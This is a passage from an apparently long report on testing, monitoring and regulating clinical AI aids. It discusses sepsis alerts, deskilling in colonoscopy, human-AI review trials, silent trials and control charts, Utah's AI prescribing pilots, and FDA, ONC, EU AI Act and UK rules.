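| Epic Deterioration Index | 121,471 | 82% |

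At least one of the researchers is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so an independent replication would be useful. NEWS is public and needs no machine learning, yet it flagged slightly more of these patients than Epic's index did and produced fewer alerts.

A sepsis aid can also send few enough alerts that staff keep responding to them. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one called COMPOSER. It compares each patient's data with its training examples and returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score when they are too different. The researchers had previously reported that this reduced false alarms by 75%. In two San Diego emergency departments, each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month and closed only about 5.9% of them without acknowledgement. In more than half of the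 responses, the nurse said they would notify a doctor immediately.

In the five months after COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with a forecast of 11.4% without it (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Only one of the two hospitals improved significantly. The COMPOSER results are good evidence that staff will respond to a sepsis alert if it is rare enough, but weaker evidence that their responses saved lives.

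### Loss of skill

Even a reviewer who checks carefully today may become less able to do so after years of relying on an aid. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but they continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study.

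The share of unaided colonoscopies that found an adenoma or a cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They did not find significantly fewer advanced adenomas, and they found six cancers before and eight afterwards.

The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. The later group had a larger share of men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen. Other differences may have lowered it. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, and a hurried withdrawal can miss growths. Such experienced doctors also seem unlikely to have lost much of their skill in three months. They may instead have searched less actively once they were used to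 the software pointing things out. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos with a similar aid.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study's results as a sign that doctors learn from the software over time. The software also seems to help while it is running. In a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with an aid and 36.7% without one. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gap could arise because doctors in such trials get worse at unaided examinations. Researchers would need a comparison group of doctors who have never used the software to test this.

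### When people and AI do better together

The strongest recent evidence for combined review comes from a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that in 5,264 pairs of readings, the system helped pathologists correct 477 diagnoses, while another 32 went from right to wrong. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 83% to 91%.

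The system's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of the readings, or 2.3%. One can calculate from the published counts how the pathologists' final diagnoses compared with the system's.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist's final diagnosis right | 4,778 | 26 |
| Pathologist's final diagnosis wrong | 366 | 94 |

Pathologists using the system did better than pathologists working alone, but the system alone would have been right almost 98% of the time on these slides. Pathologists using it correctly disagreed with it 26 times and wrongly disagreed with it 366 times, so they made more errors by trusting it too little than by trusting it too much.

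Automation bias explains few of the 94 errors in the last column. In only 12 of them had the pathologist been right alone and then adopted the system's mistake. In 81 others, the pathologist had already been wrong. Working alone, pathologists would have correctly diagnosed at most a third of the 120 readings where the system was wrong. The slides that the software got wrong were mostly hard for people too, which makes human review less useful as a second check.

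Trials of language models show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although it performed strongly by itself. In a second trial, doctors who used it made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform the model alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who consulted the AI either before or after forming their own opinion did better than those using conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI.

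A reviewer improves on an aid only by overruling it correctly more often than wrongly. Suppose a doctor and an aid disagree in 200 cases, and the aid is right in 150 of them and the doctor in 50. If the doctor accepts the aid's answer in 80% of these cases, regardless of who is right, the final answer is right in 130 of them (120 from accepting and 10 from overruling). Always accepting the aid's answer would get 150 right. To get more than 150 right, the doctor needs some way to tell which disagreements are the aid's mistakes.

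Trials on ordinary cases don't show that hospitals should remove the reviewer, because they include few of the failures reviewers are there to catch, such as an empty upload or a result filed under the wrong patient's name. When such a failure occurs, the doctor may have decisive information that the aid lacks.

When clinicians and software work well together, the software often provides something the clinician can check. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, AI support improved emergency specialists' results on subtle cases by 42.6 percentage points. A possible pneumothorax is visible in a particular place, so a doctor who overlooked it can look again. COMPOSER's designers instead made alerts rare and gave nurses a clear next step.

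Asking people to decide before they see the aid's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. Their first opinion is then independent, and any disagreement with the aid is a signal to look again. But the doctor has to do a full unaided reading first, so a hospital that bought the aid to save time would lose much of the saving.

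## Checks that would have caught the documented failures

Clinicians overrule only some of an aid's mistakes, so a hospital has to find most faults before anyone acts on a score. Nearly every documented clinical failure suggests a check that would have exposed it, and several of these checks require few resources.

| Check | Failure behind it | Who runs it, and when | Result that stops use |
|---|---|---|---|
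| Label review | Care-management scores that predicted spending; liver scores that ignored survival after five years | The buyer's clinicians, before purchase | Patients with equal scores differ in the need the aid is meant to serve |
| Audit of input times | Epic's first sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders | The hospital's data team, on past records, before purchase | Scores from before the first order are close to chance |
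| Cue tests | Melanoma scores raised by ink; pneumothorax models that relied on drains | The manufacturer or an independent laboratory, before sale and after each retraining | Adding or removing the cue changes more flags than an agreed limit |
| Silent trial | Excess recalls by Google's mammography system in London | The hospital, before staff see any output | No threshold gives both acceptable sensitivity and a manageable workload |
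| Equipment re-test | Mammography scores that shifted on a new machine | The imaging department, before the aid's scores count on that machine | Flag rate or accuracy falls outside the limits from the silent trial |
| Monitoring | Sepsis alerts during COVID-19; slow decline in Russian hospitals | A named person at the hospital, every week | A large change that nobody can explain |
| Reviewer audit | Radiologists who accepted wrong ratings | The department's quality lead, before launch and then yearly | Wrong advice costs more correct diagnoses than right advice adds |

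How strict each limit should be is a judgement about harm, like the choice of a threshold.

### Labels, input times and cues

In a label review, the reviewers first ask who would get a low score if the model predicted its label perfectly. For a model that predicts next year's spending, a nurse would soon think of patients who rarely get to a clinic. The reviewers then compare how sick different groups of patients are at the same score, as Obermeyer's team did with chronic conditions. They should also make a simulated patient sicker and check whether the predicted risk falls. This test would have revealed the error in the liver formulas, which predicted longer survival for patients with a tumour.

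The audit of input times needs to record when each event happened and when the model could first have used the resulting input. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 2 p.m., the result arrives at 4 p.m., and the archive files it under 2 p.m. A model tested on that archive will receive the result two hours before it was available. Once the times are correct, the hospital can repeat Kamran's test, counting only the scores from before the first treatment or test order. Epic's second version would have passed this check, but its first would have failed.

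Cue tests can be small because each image serves as its own comparison. If a tester adds ink to 60 harmless moles and no flag changes, the true rate of change is probably below 5%, since a 5% rate would leave all 60 unchanged less than one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). In Winkler's experiment, ink changed far more than 5% of the flags. If the tester can't edit the cue convincingly, as with some chest drains, they can measure accuracy separately in patients without it. The tester should also submit a blank image, for which the aid should return no score.

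These tests cover only the cues somebody has thought of. A buyer's staff can suggest more cues, because they know which patients get stickers, dressings or a portable scanner.

### A silent trial and a local threshold

A silent trial tests the aid on results that arrive late or not at all, a problem that isn't visible in cleaned archival data. It also measures accuracy before alerts affect treatment, so an alert that prevents sepsis isn't counted as a false alarm.

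The trial's most practical result is a threshold. No single threshold would have suited all four health systems in the 2026 study of Epic's second version, because the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. At Epic's recommended starting score of 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three would have caught more than 60% but with extra false alarms.

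To set its own threshold, a hospital finds the score that the desired share of septic patients reached in the first half of the trial. It then counts how many flags a day that score would have produced. If the wards can't handle that many, the hospital has to accept more missed cases or leave the aid off. It uses the second half of the trial to check whether the threshold works on new patients. One of the London screening services needed such a check, because its first correction was too small.

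A silent run is also useful when a hospital replaces a model. Wong and colleagues report that the four health systems kept calculating the first version's scores in the background after switching their alerts to the second, which allowed a direct comparison.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to know it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for a proportion *p* and a margin *d* gives

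$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times0.8\times0.2}{0.05^2}\approx 246.$$

The 246 cases must all be patients with sepsis, because sensitivity is calculated only from true cases. At a prevalence of 3.3%, the average across the four health systems, the hospital needs about 7,450 encounters (246/0.033) to find that many.

The University of Michigan recorded 1,345 hospital stays with sepsis in four months, so it would reach 246 in about three weeks. MetroHealth, where sepsis was rarer, would need about seven weeks. A small hospital with 20 encounters a day and average sepsis prevalence would need just over a year.

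Checking a subgroup takes even longer. Oregon had 53 septic stays by Black patients in about 17 months. At that rate, it would take nearly seven years to measure sensitivity for Black patients to within five percentage points.

The PPV is quicker to measure, because a hospital only has to follow up the patients the aid flagged. Measuring a PPV of 20% also takes 246 observations, but each observation is a flagged patient, and MetroHealth would collect that many in under three weeks. However, the PPV doesn't account for the patients the aid missed.

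The same arithmetic limits monitoring. If the small hospital's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% just after its trial, the hospital would need another year of cases to estimate the new sensitivity as precisely. During that year, about 25 more septic patients would go unflagged than if sensitivity had stayed at 80%.

### Signals that do not wait for outcomes

A hospital can count missing inputs, late results and flags every day without knowing any diagnoses. In the Russian hospitals, calibration worsened as missing inputs increased. In London, the excess recalls were visible from the flag rate alone.

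All of these numbers vary from week to week for no particular reason, and a control chart helps separate that variation from a real change. Suppose an aid recalled 5% of women in a screening service's silent trial, and the service sees 1,000 women a week. If nothing changes, the weekly recall rate will have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{1000}}\approx 0.7\text{ percentage points}.$$

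The service draws a centre line at 5% and limits three standard deviations away on each side, at 2.9% and 7.1%, and plots the rate every week. Chance alone would put a point outside the limits about once in seven years, so any such point is a good reason to investigate. A rate like London's, between 11% and 12%, would have crossed the upper limit in the first week. The lower limit matters just as much, because an aid that suddenly flags very few women may have stopped receiving usable images.

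A weekly chart can be slow to detect a modest change, and it doesn't account for changes in which patients attend. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a cumulative chart that addresses both problems. FAMOS is a shared monitoring service built by the company Newton's Tree, some of whose staff co-wrote the study. The researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray aids on past images at two groups of British hospitals.

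For each finding, such as an enlarged heart, a statistical model first estimates the chance *p* that the aid would normally report it in a patient of that age and sex. Each new X-ray then adds an amount *W* to a running total. To detect a doubling of the odds, the amount is

$$W=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{2}{1+p} & \text{if the aid reports the finding}\\[2ex] -\ln(1+p) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

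If *p* is 10%, a reported finding adds 0.60 and an unreported one subtracts 0.10. In the usual version, the total can't fall below zero. While the aid behaves normally, the total tends to sink back towards zero. If the odds of a report have doubled, it climbs by about 0.03 per X-ray on average, so a chart with a limit of 3 would signal after roughly 100 X-rays. To set each limit, Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 sequences in which nothing changed and chose the value that about 5% of them crossed.

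At the one site with usable data, four charts signalled. One aid reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two changes in the aorta less often, and the other reported too many masses in the middle of the chest. Some of these signals may be false. With a 5% risk of a false signal on each chart, 80 charts would produce about four even if both aids were stable.

FAMOS also looked for unusual images and marked 78 of 898. That count means little, because the researchers set the cut-off to mark nearly a tenth of almost any collection. But most of the marked images had a real problem, often a badly positioned patient, which staff could have corrected by taking another picture.

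A signal shows that something has changed, but not what. Investigators should first check for missing inputs and new equipment, then for a change in the patients, and only then adjust a threshold. None of these charts will change if only the ranking gets worse, so the hospital still has to keep its slower count of outcomes.

### New machines and software updates

A hospital should treat a new scanner, or an update to a scanner's software, almost like a new site. To do this, it needs a list of every device that supplies images to each aid, and a contract that requires suppliers to announce updates. The aid runs on the new equipment without showing its scores to clinicians, while the imaging department compares those scores with the ones from the old equipment. In the mammography study by Roschewitz's group, images from about 250 women were enough to realign the scores.

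Comparing scores isn't enough, however. As the ultrasound update showed, the department needs patients with known diagnoses to tell whether an aid has become more or less accurate. Where practical, it can measure a group of these patients with both the old and the new version. If the results are poor, it can withhold the aid's scores on the new machine and keep using them on the other machines.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

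FAMOS also recorded how often readers accepted the aids' findings over ten sessions. Acceptance stayed at about 72% at one site, where the readers were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside for the work. At the other site, where the readers were junior doctors who fitted the work around clinical duties, acceptance rose from about 70% to just over 80%, according to the fitted model, although no individual reader's record crossed the control limits.

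Rising agreement might mean that the doctors had stopped checking, or that they had learned when the aid was reliable. Luis and colleagues had no correct diagnoses to compare with, so they could not tell the two apart. Marcus Schabacker, head of the safety organisation ECRI, has a similar worry about clinicians who only glance at an X-ray after software has read it. He argued in a talk covered by Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) that a hospital has to audit whether such a review catches errors.

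The obvious way to find out is to give reviewers cases in which the aid is known to be wrong. The quality lead collects old cases with confirmed diagnoses, including some that the aid missed, some that it wrongly flagged and a larger number that it got right. Each reader interprets half of them alone and half with the aid, then swaps some weeks later, much as the Nottingham mammogram readers did. To estimate a 50% catch rate to within ten points takes about 96 readings of the aid's errors, or ten cases each for ten readers. (It takes somewhat more in practice, because readings of the same case are not independent.)

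The test also needs cases that the aid got right, to judge whether it helps more than it harms. Doctors will nearly always do worse when the aid's advice is wrong, but the aid can still be worth using if right advice is common enough and helps enough. Planting errors in live patients' cases would make the test more realistic, but it is hard to justify unless the software reveals each error before the doctor signs the report.

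### Authority to suspend an aid and return it to service

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained about how many there were. A control chart might have shown the problem sooner, but it would have helped only if someone had been allowed to act on it.

Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions that must be assigned to someone before an aid goes live: overriding it for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. Any clinician should be able to override it for a patient. Someone on duty needs the power to suspend it without waiting for a committee or the supplier, and the unit needs to have rehearsed working without it. For example, a screening service that has replaced its second reader with an aid has to be able to find a second reader when the aid is suspended.

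Returning an aid to service should take more evidence than suspending it. The aid should first pass the test it failed, then run silently until its flag rate is back within the limits. A supplier's statement that it has fixed the fault is not enough, and whoever promised savings from the aid should not make the decision.

People can disagree about when to suspend an AI system, as they did in Utah. The company Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions under a state programme that temporarily waives rules so that companies can test AI. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, objecting that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board. Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state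 could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

The physician's approval was a safeguard, but its strength depended on how carefully the physicians checked. The board was only advisory, so it could warn of problems but could not stop the pilot.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system issue new prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne send Nolla Health's app photographs of their face and answers to its questions, and the app can prescribe only from a short list of creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which oversight loosens in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives different details.

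| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah's office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes alone, with daily review afterwards, for 500 patients | Weekly review afterwards |
| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly audit of at least 10% |

According to the state, the AI can leave the first stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks the prescription or refers the patient to a person, for example when the patient is pregnant or has severe acne.

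The first stage is well suited to catching common errors. If the AI chose the wrong cream for one patient in ten, physicians would have about ten chances to notice among the first 100. But they are approving a prescription the AI has already written, and the mammogram experiments suggest that some would accept a wrong one. The company's figure of more than 96% agreement is therefore hard to interpret. A fairer test would have at least one physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

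The staged review is likely to miss rare errors. If the AI mistakes something dangerous for acne in one patient in 1,000, there is only about a 10% chance that such a patient will be among the first 100. The error is more likely to occur later, when only 10% of cases are audited. A perfect record on hard stops can also be weak evidence when few patients should trigger one. If ten early patients should trigger a hard stop and all ten do, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Testing the system on invented patients would show much sooner how often it misses such cases, and the state does have outside auditors stress-test the system's rules.

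Some errors would escape every stage. If a woman doesn't yet know she is pregnant, a physician reading her file has no more information than the AI. A wrong diagnosis may become apparent only when the cream fails, weeks after the review, so the pilot needs to follow up patients as well as prescriptions. Phone cameras also change constantly, which can gradually change the photographs the AI receives. The AI has to stop prescribing alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything, after a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, but a gradual change in photographs wouldn't count as any of these.

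Even so, review after the fact is reasonable for this aid, because a patient can stop using a cream the next day. It would be much less suitable for a drug that can do lasting harm with one dose. The state's rule requires more evidence when the risk is higher.

A small number of careful, independent checks could catch more errors than continuous review, because a physician who approves hundreds of nearly identical prescriptions may stop looking closely. The American consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to pilots like these because they make human review occasional instead of continuous. That objection is sound if nothing replaces the continuous review.

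Utah has already corrected one weakness of this kind in the Doctronic pilot. Originally the AI could advance after 250 renewals in total, even if nearly all of them were for a few common drugs. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals.

### Small hospitals and shared monitoring

Few small hospitals could run all seven checks alone, but one trusted laboratory can test the label and the response to most cues for every buyer, because these are properties of the model. Thresholds, equipment and reviewers differ between hospitals, so each hospital has to check its own.

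Shared services can take over much of the remaining work. FAMOS analyses X-rays inside each hospital and sends only summaries to a central dashboard, so patients' images never leave the site. Ten small hospitals that each see 246 septic patients a year could together collect 246 cases in about five weeks, which would expose a bad update that a supplier had sent to all of them. A fault at one hospital may not show in the pooled figures, so the service should keep a separate chart for each site. If nine hospitals have a flag rate of 5% and the tenth jumps to 11%, the average rises only to 5.6%.

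The FAMOS study also lost part of its data because the platform deleted raw monitoring records after 30 days and the researchers collected those from the second site too late. A monitoring service should keep its records for at least as long as outcomes take to appear, which is years for breast screening.

Luis and colleagues didn't measure staffing or costs, so it isn't clear whether a small hospital would save money. Someone there would still have to investigate each signal. ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use and is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable.

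### The cost of delay

While a useful aid is in a silent trial, some patients miss its benefit. The San Diego study estimated that COMPOSER lowered deaths among septic patients by 1.9 percentage points. If an aid has that effect, a trial that waits for 246 septic patients would see about five deaths that the aid could have prevented (246 × 0.019), whether the hospital sees those patients in three weeks or a year. With a margin of ten points instead of five, the trial would need only 62 cases and would see about one such death.

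That is a strong argument against demanding more precision than the decision requires, but a weaker one for skipping the trial. Nobody knows beforehand whether an aid will resemble COMPOSER or the first Epic model, and a poor aid takes up staff time and may falsely reassure them. A hospital can also test the aid while introducing it by randomising the alerts, as MetroHealth did, so that some patients get the possible benefit at once and the rest provide a fair comparison.

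The case for moving quickly is strongest when patients would otherwise get no care. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that its app will reach people who would otherwise wait a long time for treatment or go without, and for mild acne the harm from an occasional error is small. But the benefit also needs to be measured. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

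## What regulators require

A hospital can choose to run all seven checks, but the law requires only some of them. In the United States and Britain, most of the requirements depend on whether the software counts as a medical device, which can depend on details such as how soon the predicted event would happen. The European Union has the broadest requirements, but most of them don't apply until December 2027 or later.

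### Clearance by comparison

American manufacturers have three main routes to market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. The De Novo route is for new kinds of lower-risk device, and the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Most AI devices take the third route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question or make the new device less safe or effective.

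Small losses can add up along a chain of such comparisons. Suppose an aid for detecting lung nodules has a sensitivity of 90%, and reviewers accept a successor with 88% as equivalent. A third product can then name the second as its predicate and be cleared with 86%, and a fourth can name the third and be cleared with 84%, although reviewers would not have accepted a six-point drop in one step.

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 the law has also let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, its risks and the tests the new version must pass. For example, the maker of a mammography aid could get permission to retrain it for new scanners, provided sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above an agreed level. Such plans are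 optional, and they cover only the manufacturer's changes to the software. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, the plan doesn't require anyone to retest the aid.

### Three devices with evidence on outcomes

Clearance seldom depends on showing that patients do better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of those 34, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. The main measure in three was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. In another 28, it was diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute.

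The true number is probably higher than three. The researchers found trials mainly by using software to collect registration numbers from the FDA's summary page for each device, so they would miss a trial that the page didn't mention, and some summaries were not available in full. They didn't search systematically for unregistered studies. They also didn't count trials that recorded deaths only as a secondary measure.

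The paper's table seems to omit at least one large trial. The paper cites MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of mammogram reading with an FDA-cleared product, but the table lists no single-country trial from outside the United States. The table also classes four of the 34 supposedly prospective trials as retrospective. Still, even if the researchers had missed 19 outcome trials for every one they found, only 4.4% of devices would have such evidence.

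Whether that is a scandal depends on the device. Radiology supplies 1,059 of the 1,357, and some of those products only sharpen images or measure organs, so a trial with deaths as its main measure would be a poor use of money. There was also no comparison with devices that don't use AI, which may have little outcome evidence too. The case for outcome trials is much stronger for an aid that changes treatment, such as a sepsis alert. (Abulibdeh and colleagues use Epic's first sepsis model to illustrate the danger of weak clearance standards, but hospitals adopted that model without any FDA clearance.)

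Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that manufacturers test devices in at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and later in outcome trials with at least 2,000. For sepsis, 2,000 would be too few. If an aid really lowered deaths among septic patients from 11.4% to 9.5%, as the San Diego study estimated for COMPOSER, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.114\times0.886+0.095\times0.905)}{(0.114-0.095)^2}\approx 4{,}060$$

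septic patients in each group, or about 8,100 in total.

### Which decision support counts as a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on that law, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a sensor or test instrument.
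2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Melanoma, X-ray and mammography aids fail the first condition, so they remain devices. Software that makes urgent predictions fails the fourth, because the FDA assumes that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the software's reasoning and is more prone to automation bias. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates the risk of a future heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours.

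Sepsis alerts seem to count as devices under this reasoning. Docnotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog post on the guidance, lists sepsis detection from real-time data among the uses that stay regulated. But FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, and Epic's first model became common without the agency's review. The American care-management score probably falls outside device law because hospitals used it to allocate places in a programme, not to diagnose or treat anyone.

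The fourth condition relies heavily on the reviewer. The FDA recommends that suppliers meet it by describing the software's purpose, inputs, training data and test results in plain language, and by having the output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A warning about missing values would help when laboratory results are late. Shortcuts are harder for the reviewer to guard against. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could see that a model was using bone density and still followed its biased advice.

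The FDA relaxed its position in 2026. It had previously expected unregulated software to offer several options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will now leave software that gives a single recommendation unregulated, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA first issued the revised guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. Between those dates, it withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

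### The label on predictive tools in health records

A second set of federal rules has covered many predictive tools outside device law since January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes certification as voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. A developer that supplies a predictive tool with certified software must disclose 31 facts about the tool, including who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how it will be maintained and monitored. The developer must also manage the tool's risks.

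Both duties remain in force until 28 December 2026, when ONC's HTI-5 rule removes them. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, confirms the date. The final rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). ONC had proposed cutting 34, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Although the final rule makes fewer cuts, one of its seven revisions ends disclosure for predictive tools.

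Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, reports ONC's reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the label had always been mainly for the staff who buy tools and check their safety, not for doctors at the bedside.

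ONC is probably right about the bedside, where nobody has time to read 31 entries. But a buyer needs this information to review a model's label and inputs. Hospitals can still demand it in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, though a small hospital has much less bargaining power than a large chain.

Relying on the other two regimes also leaves gaps. Many tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review. The discrimination rule covers them and requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs. That search would have missed the care-management score, because race was not one of its inputs. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to discover the problem first.

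### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A medical decision aid is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. The Act lists other high-risk uses, including emergency triage and decisions about public benefits.

Providers, the companies that build these systems, must examine their training data for biases and gaps. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, a duty that closely matches the way the spending label failed. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias.

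Unusually, the Act also places duties on deployers, such as hospitals and public agencies. They must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider. A jump in recalls like the one in London would call for at least an investigation under these rules, although the Act sets no numerical limits.

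Providers must also collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries. Under both laws, reporting depends on somebody connecting the incident to the system, so a missed cancer that looks like an ordinary hard case is as likely to go unreported in Europe as in America.

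Few of these duties apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in 2026 delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are exempt from most of the duties until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Meanwhile, a European hospital's diagnostic aids remain subject to device law, which requires manufacturers to monitor them.

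### British surveillance after sale

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its strongest relevant rules are the post-market surveillance regulations, which took effect in England, Scotland and Wales on 16 June 2025 and apply to all medical devices, with or without AI. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

Every manufacturer must have a plan for collecting information about its device in use, and must look for trends as well as single accidents. It has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two for a serious threat to public health. The definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm, which matters for software because a wrong score injures a patient only through what somebody then does or fails to do. Makers of higher-risk devices must also summarise their findings in regular safety reports.

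A trend requirement could expose a slow decline that no single report would show. But the manufacturer can only analyse the information it receives, and these regulations don't oblige a hospital to count flags or follow up patients. If the London screening services had not been part of a study, Google might have learned about the excess recalls only when staff complained.

### Fraud and benefit decisions

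Device law does not apply to fraud and benefit screening, but the EU AI Act covers some of it. The Act classes software as high-risk if a public authority uses it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Dutch childcare model and Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably both qualify. The agency has to assess the effects on people's rights before it first uses such software, and a person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act exempts the detection of financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so a bank's card-fraud model isn't high-risk on that ground.

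The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A European agency that copied MiDAS or Robodebt would probably have no duties under the Act, although those systems did more documented harm than any model in Amsterdam.

European data-protection law depends less on the technology. It restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes without human involvement, whether the software uses machine learning or simple arithmetic. British law has a similar restriction and tests whether a person's involvement was meaningful. That is why it mattered that HMRC told auditors it had made no automated decisions, on the grounds that staff suspended each Child Benefit payment by hand.

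In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 directs federal agencies to test and monitor AI that is a main basis for decisions about benefits, and to give people a way to appeal. It doesn't bind state agencies such as the one that ran MiDAS, and people harmed by MiDAS had to rely on the courts. Contracts can provide some of the missing protection. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months of the WISeR pilot, Medicare's agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI contractors. The public learned of these demands only because EFF sued for the records.

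### Who answers for a clinical aid

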